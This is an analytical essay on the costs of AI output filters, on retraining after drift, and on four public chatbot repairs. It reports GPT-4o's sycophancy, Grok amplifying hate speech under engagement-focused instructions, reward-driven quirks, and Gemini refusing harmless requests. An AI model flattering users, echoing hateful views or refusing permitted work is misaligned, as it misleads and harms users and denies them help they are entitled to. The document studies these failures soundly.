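Suppose a filter detects 95% of bad outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. The table shows what happens to 100,000 outputs when bad ones are rare and when they are common.

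| | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 20 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs blocked | 95 | 4,750 |
| Bad outputs missed | 5 | 250 |
| Good outputs blocked | 999 | 950 |
| Share of blocked outputs that are bad | 9% | 83% |

The filter is the same in both columns. Its wrongful blocks hardly change in number, but each bad output it stops costs about ten wrongful blocks in the first case and 0.2 in the second. By Bayes' rule,

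odds that a blocked output is bad = (detection rate / false-alarm rate) × odds that any output is bad

and the first factor here is 95. An operator who installs a filter during an emergency may find that most of its blocks are justified. Once the emergency passes, most of them may fall on innocent users, even though nobody has touched the filter.

When bad outputs are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of blocks that are justified far more than improving detection does. Raising the detection rate to 100% would leave that share at 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would raise it to 66%.

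Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report similar rates for a monitor in real use. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. With Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, about 7% of its flags would be correct. That is more tolerable for a monitor than for a filter that blocks replies, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time instead of denying a user an answer. The monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

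The false-positive rate can also change with the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's filter, reports false positives on 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU and 26.05% of harder ones from GPQA. If GPQA-style questions rose from 5% to 20% of a chemistry service's traffic, the overall rate would rise from 2.7% to 6.4%. The developers attribute these false positives mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, because larger classifiers generally produced fewer of them at the same level of protection.

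### What filters have cost in use

The first version of Anthropic's filter increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. For the next version, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and about 1% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as the share of all traffic that the filter flagged in a shadow deployment, where it ran on live traffic without acting on it. If so, the figure includes any harmful requests it flagged, and the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

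Much of the compute saving comes from using two stages. In an intermediate version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, checking everything with the first uses 0.33 and rechecking a tenth uses 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only sends exchanges for another check. The final version uses the probe as its first stage, which adds almost no compute because the model has already produced the activations. According to United Nations University, this probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, so roughly one flagged exchange in 110 ends in a refusal.

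Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with much broader filters, covering cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. Anthropic called them deliberately conservative and warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. The company said the filters switched users to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The figure is also per session, and a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange independently had even a 0.05% chance of triggering a filter, about 2.5% of sessions with 50 exchanges would be affected.

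Users may also pay for requests that a filter blocks by mistake. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any reply. It does not charge for early blocks in most other categories, where false positives are more common.

Anthropic measured all of these rates on its own products, and none of them includes the harm to someone who needed an answer and did not get it.

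### When the filter needs retraining

Distribution shift can make a filter's classifier less accurate too. If only the frequency of harmful requests has changed, the constant from Bayes' rule can correct the classifier's scores. A new kind of harmful request is harder to handle, because the classifier may give it a low score.

The operator then has to choose between patching the filter's classifier and retraining it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) patch it with a layer that estimates whether each verdict is correct. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the layer always improved agreement with the operator's policy. In the best case, it caught 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed. It also gives a warning of drift without new labels. The operator updates the layer first and retrains the classifier only if that fails within a set budget for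 labelled examples. In a simulated deployment with ten kinds of harm that the layer had not been trained on, updating the layer was enough for most episodes of drift.

Some shifts need no response. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on toxic-language filters, notes that inputs can change measurably without making a filter less accurate. It recommends checking the filter's behavior, particularly on high-risk content, and retraining on the most informative examples instead of a random sample of recent ones.

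A filter may also need to change when the model does. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that classifiers that read a model's internal representations are usually built on the assumption that an update leaves those representations almost the same. A more capable model may need a stricter filter even if the traffic stays the same. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it had stronger cybersecurity skills than Fable 5. The wider margin blocks some requests that are probably harmless, but improvements to the safeguards still gave Fable 5.1 fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

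Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules that define permitted content, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and professional research requests, but gave no figure for how many the classifier missed. Fable 5 still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

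### Where a broad block makes sense

Suppose that letting a bad output through does harm H, and blocking a good one does harm B. An output that is bad with probability p is worth blocking when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or

p > B / (B + H)

If a missed bad output is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being bad. A filter can therefore be good even if only 9% of its blocks are correct, or about one for every ten wrongful blocks. For the shop, ten wrongful blocks might be too many to prevent one 20-euro refund that the customer isn't owed, but not to prevent advice to open a machine while it is plugged in.

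Anthropic argues that its first biology filter had to be broad because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The broad filter let people use the model in other fields while the company worked on a better one.

Developers can also test a filter separately from the model. They can run a new version in shadow mode on live traffic, count what it would have blocked, and compare it with the old version before it affects any user. They also don't have to retest the whole model, as they would after retraining.

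### The label that Google removed

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label, and promised longer-term fixes. Two former Google employees later told The New York Times that the training images had included too few photos of Black people (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

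Removing the label stopped this insult completely, but it also hid every photo of a real gorilla. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked then but failed when The New York Times tried them in 2023, so the restriction seems to have widened over eight years. Google explained that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

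Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". People rarely need to search for gorillas, and with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion mistake will happen to somebody. The block is a reasonable use of the threshold rule, because H is very large and B is small. But the case for it weakens as the image model improves, because it prevents fewer mistakes while hiding just as many photos of real gorillas. Google could count those mistakes by running the label without showing it to users. According to The New York Times, the company worked on the technology internally but never let users judge the results.

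Blocking one label also does not prevent related mistakes. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, a problem the company had to fix separately before release. Apple's photo app could not find most primates in 2023 either. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching the app for "dog" and getting a portrait of a Black grandmother. These were different systems, and Damien's is a single case, but the harmful confusion involved a label that nobody had blocked.

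It is unclear whether Google's block is still in place. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, says it is, nearly a decade later, but mentions no new test. Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) reports complaints that the app's newer AI search struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, which could be due to a block or just poor search. The New York Times's 2023 test remains the best direct evidence. Google may have added other blocks to Photos since then. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) relays one user's report that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned none of the user's own pictures, while "beer" worked normally.

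## What did four public repairs of deployed chatbots show?

OpenAI, xAI and Google have each publicly explained how one of their chatbots went wrong and what they did about it. In four such episodes between 2024 and 2026, the companies used quick patches or shutdowns mainly to limit the damage while they prepared more thorough repairs. They could do this before they fully understood the fault, much as a forecaster can correct for an error without knowing its cause. But in one episode the fault was in the system prompt, and the company fixed it by deleting part of the prompt. The episodes also show that companies can return to an earlier version instead of patching or retraining.

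### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, soon after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors and asked colleagues to check for those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The company did not find these increases especially alarming.

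The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

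The prompt was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had used a special reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, a training stage that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained goblins, and the company then used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most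 of the frogs were legitimate.)

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and this patch made the creatures less common in GPT-5.4's replies. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the ordinary rate, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because the patch withdrew the prompt that brought out the habit but did not remove the habit from the training data.

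OpenAI removed the reward that caused the problem and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, so the company added a rule to Codex's instructions. The rule, which Willison (2026) quotes in full, forbids talking about goblins, five other named creatures or animals in general, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

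That condition is useful because a programmer may be working on a game with trolls in it. The rule was also easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who liked the goblins.

OpenAI did not publish how much the rule reduced the goblins, and its account stops at GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether later models still needed the rule. In *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers moving to a later model, OpenAI does not mention goblins but recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, while keeping style guidance that corrects a measured gap. Testing the goblin rule this way would mean giving a newer model ordinary coding tasks with and without the rule and counting the creatures it mentions. An unnecessary rule may lower performance, since leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of OpenAI's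 own coding tests. Anthropic had already dropped its rule against words such as "genuinely" when it released a newer Claude model.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

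The new prompt therefore only had to work for a day or two. OpenAI's accounts include neither the prompt's wording nor a measurement of its effect, so the episode shows how fast a company can apply a patch but not how well this one worked.

OpenAI acted before it had fully worked out the cause. A few days later, its "early assessment" was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

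OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the problem. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial and the new reward both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please the people rating it would tend to do well in the trial.

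In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to change both its training methods and its system prompts. It then decided to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioral problems block a release, even if other measurements looked good.

The rollback did not guarantee a model free of sycophancy, a risk OpenAI staff had been discussing in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Users got back an earlier version whose responses OpenAI considered more balanced. They also lost any real improvements in the update, which OpenAI had designed to make better use of memory and newer data.

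### When to go back

A company can compare a rollback with a patch by working out what each is worth per day. Let b be the value of the new version's improvements over the old one, and f the harm from its fault. Suppose a patch removes a share e of that harm but has side effects that cost k. Compared with the old version, the daily results are

- new version without a patch: b − f
- new version with the patch: b − (1 − e)f − k
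- rollback: 0

Suppose the coffee-machine shop gets a new version of its chatbot that saves 300 euros of staff time a day but also promises 500 euros a day in refunds that the shop does not owe. Without a patch, the new version is 200 euros a day worse than the old one. If a system-prompt rule prevents 80% of those refunds and its side effects cost 50 euros a day, the patched version is 150 euros a day better than the old one. If the rule prevents only 40% of them, the patched version is 50 euros a day worse, and the shop should go back to the old one. The patched and old versions break even when the rule prevents half of the refunds.

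The shop may not know e until it has tried the rule for a while, but it already knows how the old version behaves, which is a reason to restore that version first when the possible harm is serious. A company can also do both, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, since a new prompt can take effect while the slower rollback continues.

Going back made much less sense for the goblins. Returning to GPT-5.4 would have meant giving up every improvement in GPT-5.5 to avoid a verbal habit that GPT-5.4 already had in a milder form. With a large b and a small f, even a rule that worked only some of the time could be worth having.

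These calculations assume that the new version caused the fault. If the shop's new return period caused the refunds instead, the old version would make the same mistake, and rolling back would only lose the 300 euros a day. Rollback is of little use to economic forecasters for the same reason, since the old model is the one that fails after a location shift.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

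To find the harmful lines, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed:

- One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
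- The last told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize engaging replies over its core values and reinforce any views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

The fault resembled a slope shift in that the line about tone made Grok's replies depend more heavily on the posts it was answering. A friendly post would probably have received a friendly reply, so a test on ordinary posts could easily have missed the danger.

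xAI removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. If the instructions were the whole cause, retraining would have been the wrong repair. Adding a rule against hateful replies might have helped, but the harmful lines would have stayed in the prompt and worked against it.

The evidence for xAI's explanation is suggestive but incomplete, since its statement gives no results from the experiments. Separate tests by The New York Times show that Grok's system prompts could change its answers considerably. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters applied xAI's past prompts to Grok and asked it 41 political questions. The company's prompt changes up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business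 version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. These tests measured political leaning, so they don't directly show what caused the hateful posts of 8 July.

The Decoder reports that xAI had already told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers by 6 July, the day before the update that the company blamed for the posts. If that instruction contributed to the posts, the cause was partly a deliberate change and not just old code.

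xAI also kept changing Grok's instructions after the repair. On 11 July, it told Grok to act more independently and not to trust mainstream media blindly. Four days later, it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. A company can change a prompt within days, but mistakes can reach users just as quickly. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone had added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated such views in public before xAI disabled the change.

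### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and about three weeks later stopped it from making pictures of people. Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive.

Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. This is a reasonable default when someone asks for football players or a person walking a dog, since the request doesn't say what the people look like and users live all over the world. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly called for a specific appearance, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting.

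Raghavan does not say whether this tuning changed the weights of Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature, or worked outside the model, for example through added instructions. The episode is therefore not clear evidence for or against patches or retraining. Both could lead to the same mistake, which was applying a correction for most requests to all of them.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests for pictures leave people's appearance open and 5 do not. A correction that always adds variety will suit the 95 and spoil the other 5. The 100 pictures together would then show more variety than if the 5 had come out right, so a tester who measured only overall variety would count the mistake as an improvement. Testers have to check separately the requests that the correction should leave unchanged.

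Gemini's second fault was that the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely. Switching off all pictures of people prevented the inaccurate ones, but it also removed the good ones and did nothing for users whose harmless requests the model had refused. Google planned to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before switching it back on, but Raghavan gave no date.

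### The repairs compared

The table compares the first measures the companies took to contain each fault. For the goblins, it covers the rule for GPT-5.5 but not the earlier retirement of the Nerdy personality.

| Episode | First measure | Was the cause known? | Was it conditional? | Was it temporary? | Could the company go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Rule in Codex's instructions | Probably | Yes, it allowed relevant creatures | Unclear | Only to GPT-5.4, which had the same habit |
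| GPT-4o | New system prompt | Not fully | Wording not published in OpenAI's accounts | Yes, the rollback followed within two days | Yes, and it did |
| Grok | Switching the bot off | Unclear, but xAI explained it within days | No | Yes | Yes, by removing the outdated instructions |
| Gemini | Switching off pictures of people | Unclear, but Google explained it soon afterwards | No, it covered all people | Google intended it to be | Only by withdrawing the new feature |

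A company can block a whole category of output or restore an old version without knowing the cause of the problem, but it needs to know more to write a good condition. OpenAI could allow mentions of creatures when they were relevant because it knew which words were the problem and when they were appropriate. Google would have needed a reliable way to recognise requests that called for specific people, and lacking one was part of the original fault.

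Knowing the cause also affects how long a patch has to last. OpenAI could expect to drop the goblin rule eventually because it had removed the reward that encouraged the habit. If it hadn't, each new model might have needed the same rule, or a longer one as other creatures appeared in its responses.

All four faults came from the companies' own mistakes, not from a change in the outside world like the shop's new return period. OpenAI introduced the goblins and GPT-4o's flattery through training. Grok's instructions changed suddenly, which is a kind of distribution shift, but xAI caused it. Google's tuning failed on requests that it had not allowed for, although they were predictable from the start. The episodes are therefore better evidence about how to contain a company's own mistakes than about how to protect a sound model when the world changes.

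The four repairs are also a small and unusual sample. Companies tend to explain failures that the public has already noticed, and they may never describe a patch that worked without attracting attention. None of the companies gave a figure for how much its first measure reduced the fault, so these cases can't show how often a patch alone would have been enough.

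## How can a sound correction be told from one that hides a fault?

A patch that hides a fault can remove as many errors as a sound one, so a drop in errors does not distinguish them. Better checks are whether the errors had the pattern the patch assumes, whether they persist, and whether the patch works on cases not used to write it. Someone also has to keep measuring the model without the patch, because otherwise the records may stop showing a fault that is still in the weights.

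### The pattern of the errors

Adding a constant to a forecast assumes that every forecast misses by about the same amount. A forecaster can check this by sorting past errors by the inputs. For example, the shop's troublesome new coffee machine brings four messages per sale instead of three, so the old forecasts are 150 too low in weeks with 150 sales and 250 too low in weeks with 250. Adding the average error, 200, leaves them 50 too high in quiet weeks and 50 too low in busy ones. Because the errors grow with sales, the forecaster can see that the slope has changed.

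The shop can sort its chatbot's mistakes in the same way. The chatbot could be promising refunds that customers aren't due because the return period is now 14 days or because it tends to give in, and the two explanations lead to different expectations.

| What the staff check | If the chatbot lacks the new rule | If it gives way to insistence |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates in the bad conversations | Mostly 15 to 30 days earlier | Often more than 30 days earlier |
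| Customers who ask only once | Often get a wrong promise | Rarely get one |
| Wrong promises about warranties | No more than before | Common |
| Insistent customers after the shop adds the rule | Get the right answer | Still get some wrong promises |

In the shop's sample of 500 conversations, 30 contained an undue promise, and about five would have been normal before the return period changed. If 25 of the 30 concern machines delivered 15 to 30 days earlier, the new return period can explain the whole increase. If only ten do, the sentence about returns may still be worth adding, but the shop also has to look for another cause.

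### One bad week

A single large error may come from a lasting change or from a mistake in the data. Castle and colleagues point out that the two cases need opposite corrections, and that one observation cannot show which occurred.

The shop's forecasting equation, 500 + 0.5 × (this week's count), settles at 1,000 messages. After several ordinary weeks, the staff record 1,150 messages, 150 more than forecast. Either the intercept has risen by 150, or the true number was 1,000 and somebody counted 150 messages twice.

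| Cause | Expected count next week | Model's forecast | Right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept has risen | 1,225 | 1,075 | Add 150 |
| Counting mistake | 1,000 | 1,075 | Subtract 75 |

The forecaster should add the whole error after the break but subtract half of it after the counting mistake, because the false count has already raised the next forecast. Adding 150 after the counting mistake would increase the expected miss from 75 to 225.

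Castle and colleagues suggest that more frequent data and later revisions can help separate the two after a few periods. The shop could look at daily counts or count the week's messages again. Waiting one more week may not be enough, since ordinary noise in 150 messages could easily hide the difference.

A run of misses in one direction is better evidence. If errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, five in a row fall on the same side one time in 16, and eight in a row one time in 128. In British forecasts from the 2008 recession, the simplest GDP model's average miss was about 3.5 times its standard error. For one of the unemployment models the ratio was only about a half, which is little sign of a lasting error. The GDP ratio is somewhat too high because it treats the errors as independent. Forecasters in early 2008 also had only one or two errors to go on.

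The philosopher Karl Popper makes a similar demand of scientific tests in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He argues that scientists should reject a theory only when they find a contradicting effect that others can reproduce, not because of a few stray observations. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so engineers can rerun a chatbot conversation many times to see how often a bad reply recurs. A reply that turns up once in 1,000 reruns is a different problem from one that turns up 600 times. If another such reply could do serious harm, the developer may reasonably block it after a single case.

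### What remains after the patch

If a correction has captured the whole problem, the remaining errors should follow no pattern that the developer could have used. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls a quantity unpredictable, given some information, when that information leaves its probabilities unchanged:

P(error | information) = P(error)

Whether a correction seems sound can depend on what the reviewer knows about the errors. Errors that look random to a reviewer who knows only their dates may be easy to predict once the reviewer also knows which customers were involved.

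With numerical forecasts, the simplest check compares each error with the one before it. If neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, the correction is too small or too slow. If they tend to have opposite signs, it is too large. For example, if a forecaster adds the whole of the last error to the correction every week, the errors after a lasting shift become ε₂ − ε₁, then ε₃ − ε₂, and so on, where each ε is one week's independent noise, with variance s². Neighbouring errors share one noise term with opposite signs, so their correlation is −s²/(2s²), or −½.

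The staff can check which customers still get bad replies from the chatbot. Suppose that, with the rule about returns in place, a new sample of 500 conversations contains ten undue promises, eight of them to cafés, which account for 20% of conversations. If cafés were no more likely than households to get one, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 samples. The rule probably fails to account for something about how cafés write or what the shop has promised them.

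### Cases that nobody used

If engineers test enough rules, one will look good by chance, just as someone who divides ten conversations in enough ways will find a striking pattern. Suppose they test 20 wordings on the same 100 bad conversations, and each wording really prevents 60% of such mistakes. The standard error of each result is about 5 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will appear to prevent about 69%, but it will prevent only about 60% in new conversations.

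In philosophy, accommodation means building a theory to fit data already in hand. A theory seems to gain more support from predicting an observation that nobody used to formulate it. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting the accidents of a particular data set.

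Engineers can write a rule in response to known failures, provided that they test it on other cases, which need not be recent. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers commonly separated prediction from accommodation by time, but Hitchcock and Sober's definition depends only on whether somebody used the observation to develop the theory. Last year's transcripts are therefore a fair test if the engineers did not read them while writing the rule. The test should also include conversations that the rule is not supposed to change, such as those with customers who are owed a refund.

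### Ad hoc repairs

A hypothesis is ad hoc, in the pejorative sense, if people add it to a theory only to remove a conflict with the evidence and it has no other testable consequences. Popper's rule is that an added hypothesis must make the theory more testable. Scientists should then treat the repaired theory as a new one and test it again.

The usual example of a good repair is the hypothesis that Neptune existed. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not following the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. Adams and Leverrier kept the laws and proposed another planet beyond Uranus. They introduced it to solve that one problem, but their hypothesis also implied roughly what the planet's mass and orbit were, so astronomers could look for it. *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall, 2003) compares this hypothesis with the epicycle, a small circle that travels around the main orbit, which ancient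 astronomers added to explain the occasional backward motion of Mars. According to the usual account, the epicycle fitted the known motion and gave them nothing new to check.

Good and bad repairs can be hard to tell apart. Popper's example of a bad one was the proposal that moving objects contract just enough to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion. Worrall reports that Adolf Grünbaum showed Popper was wrong about this example, because the proposal had consequences that could be tested separately. Grünbaum also found a logical problem in Popper's idea that a good repair increases a theory's content. A theory with seven planets and a theory with eight contradict each other, so the second cannot contain everything in the first plus something more. Worrall accepts this criticism but thinks the idea behind the Neptune example is worth keeping.

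Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judges a series of repairs as a whole. The series is progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and some of the new predictions come true. It is degenerating if the versions only explain away failures. An extreme case would be a law that covers all bodies except seventeen awkward ones. Lakatos is more tolerant than Popper because he lets scientists live with exceptions as long as they still regard them as problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* quotes his phrase for this, a "temporary, ad hoc quarantine", in connection with Bohr's model of the atom. Physicists developed that model fruitfully despite a contradiction at its core.

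These standards apply to the diagnosis behind a patch, since the patch itself is an action and not a hypothesis. The diagnosis "The chatbot does not know the new return period" is like the hypothesis of Neptune, because it implies something about delivery dates and warranties that staff can check. "The chatbot sometimes promises too much" implies nothing beyond the transcripts that prompted it. *Moving Too Fast* (Scott, 2011) proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc when contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though their theory, auxiliary assumptions and evidence do not imply it. The shop's staff would make this mistake if they blamed the chatbot's ignorance of the new return period only because they had seen undue refunds, which its habit of giving way would explain equally well.

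An ad hoc patch can still be worth using. Adding back the last error can improve forecasts even if the forecaster has no idea why the level moved. But the forecaster can't conclude from the improvement that the model is now right.

### When a patch works too well

The best argument against patching is that a successful patch also removes the complaints that would have made somebody look for the cause. The forecasters' arithmetic supports this. Once the manager adds the last error every week, the forecast misses by ε₂ − ε₁ whether the level has moved by 300 messages or not at all, so nobody can tell from the corrected errors alone whether the underlying model is 300 messages out.

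Each correction equals the model's latest error, so the manager can measure the fault by recording the corrections every week. The average of nine weekly corrections after the rival's closure should be about 300, with a standard error of 150/√9, or 50. Hendry notes that intercept corrections have no rationale when a model is correctly specified. With a sound model, the corrections would average about zero, so an average that stays near 300 is evidence that the model needs refitting. If the average falls back to zero, the manager can stop correcting.

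This reply works less well for chatbots, because a rule in a system prompt has no numerical size to record. The developer has to measure the fault separately by rerunning a sample of conversations without the rule, out of customers' view. For a steering vector, the developer sets the strength to zero. For a filter, the developer counts bad drafts before the filter acts. If the fault rate stays at 6% without the patch and is 1% in the replies customers see, the patch is working but the model still has the fault.

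A log also covers only the fault that people already knew about, and nobody has to read it. In 2023, years after Google blocked gorilla labels, The New York Times found the block still in place. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew the personality that encouraged goblins and then removed the reward behind them. Lakatos's condition for tolerating an exception is that people keep treating it as a problem, and whether they do therefore depends on the organisation as well as on the measurements.

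### Forecasts after a change of policy

A well-measured patch that works today may still not help predict what will happen when conditions change. *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) gives an example in which the best available forecast after an economic break comes from a simple rule that ignores taxes. The finance minister dislikes the forecast and announces a major tax cut. Because the rule ignores taxes, its forecast stays the same and is no longer credible.

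The rule did well because it did not depend on the economic relationships that had shifted. Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, argue that being robust to a policy change makes a method less useful for predicting that change's effects.

Conversely, a model can forecast badly and still be useful for policy. A model of the tax and benefit system may predict accurately how much revenue a new tax rate would bring in, while its forecasts of total revenue fail because consumer spending has shifted. Hendry and Mizon therefore propose combining the two:

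combined forecast = robust forecast + (model's forecast with the policy − model's forecast without it)

If the model's level is wrong by the same amount in both of its forecasts, the error cancels out.

Hendry and Mizon tried this on British consumer spending from mid-1974 to mid-1976, after the first oil crisis. One model predicted spending from income but left out inflation, and it failed because inflation had changed the share of income that people spent. The robust rule repeated the latest annual growth rate. They then generated artificial data for a tax cut that raised income by 2.5%, treating a fuller model that included inflation as the truth. The table gives approximate typical forecast errors for annual spending growth, in percentage points, combining the average error with the standard deviation.

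| Forecast | First four quarters: no tax cut | First four quarters: tax cut | All eight quarters: no tax cut | All eight quarters: tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income model | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Income model with intercept correction | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Latest growth rate repeated | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Latest growth rate plus income model's tax effect | – | 0.9 | – | 2.2 |

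In the first four quarters, the tax cut almost tripled the robust rule's typical forecast error. Adding the income model's estimate of the tax effect brought the error back to 0.9, even though that model's own forecasts were off by about 2 points.

Over all eight quarters, the combination did slightly worse than the robust rule alone. The income model estimated the tax cut's average effect at about 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 in the artificial data. An estimate that is too high is still better than assuming no effect if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. But the robust rule's original forecasts were 0.75 points too high on average, and leaving out the tax cut happened to cancel part of that error.

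The robust rule also failed several standard checks on its past errors, including one for correlation between successive errors. The income model passed those checks but then forecast much worse than the rule. Patterns in past errors therefore show that a model or correction could be improved, but they are a poor guide to which one to use after a break.

The experiment shows only that the combination can work. It used artificial data from one period, and Hendry and Mizon had not yet worked out in general when the method would beat the alternatives. The method also needs a model whose estimate of the policy's effect still holds after the break, and it won't hold if the model has the wrong cause or the policy changes how people behave. They also point out that needing to combine two models that use the same information is evidence that both are incomplete.

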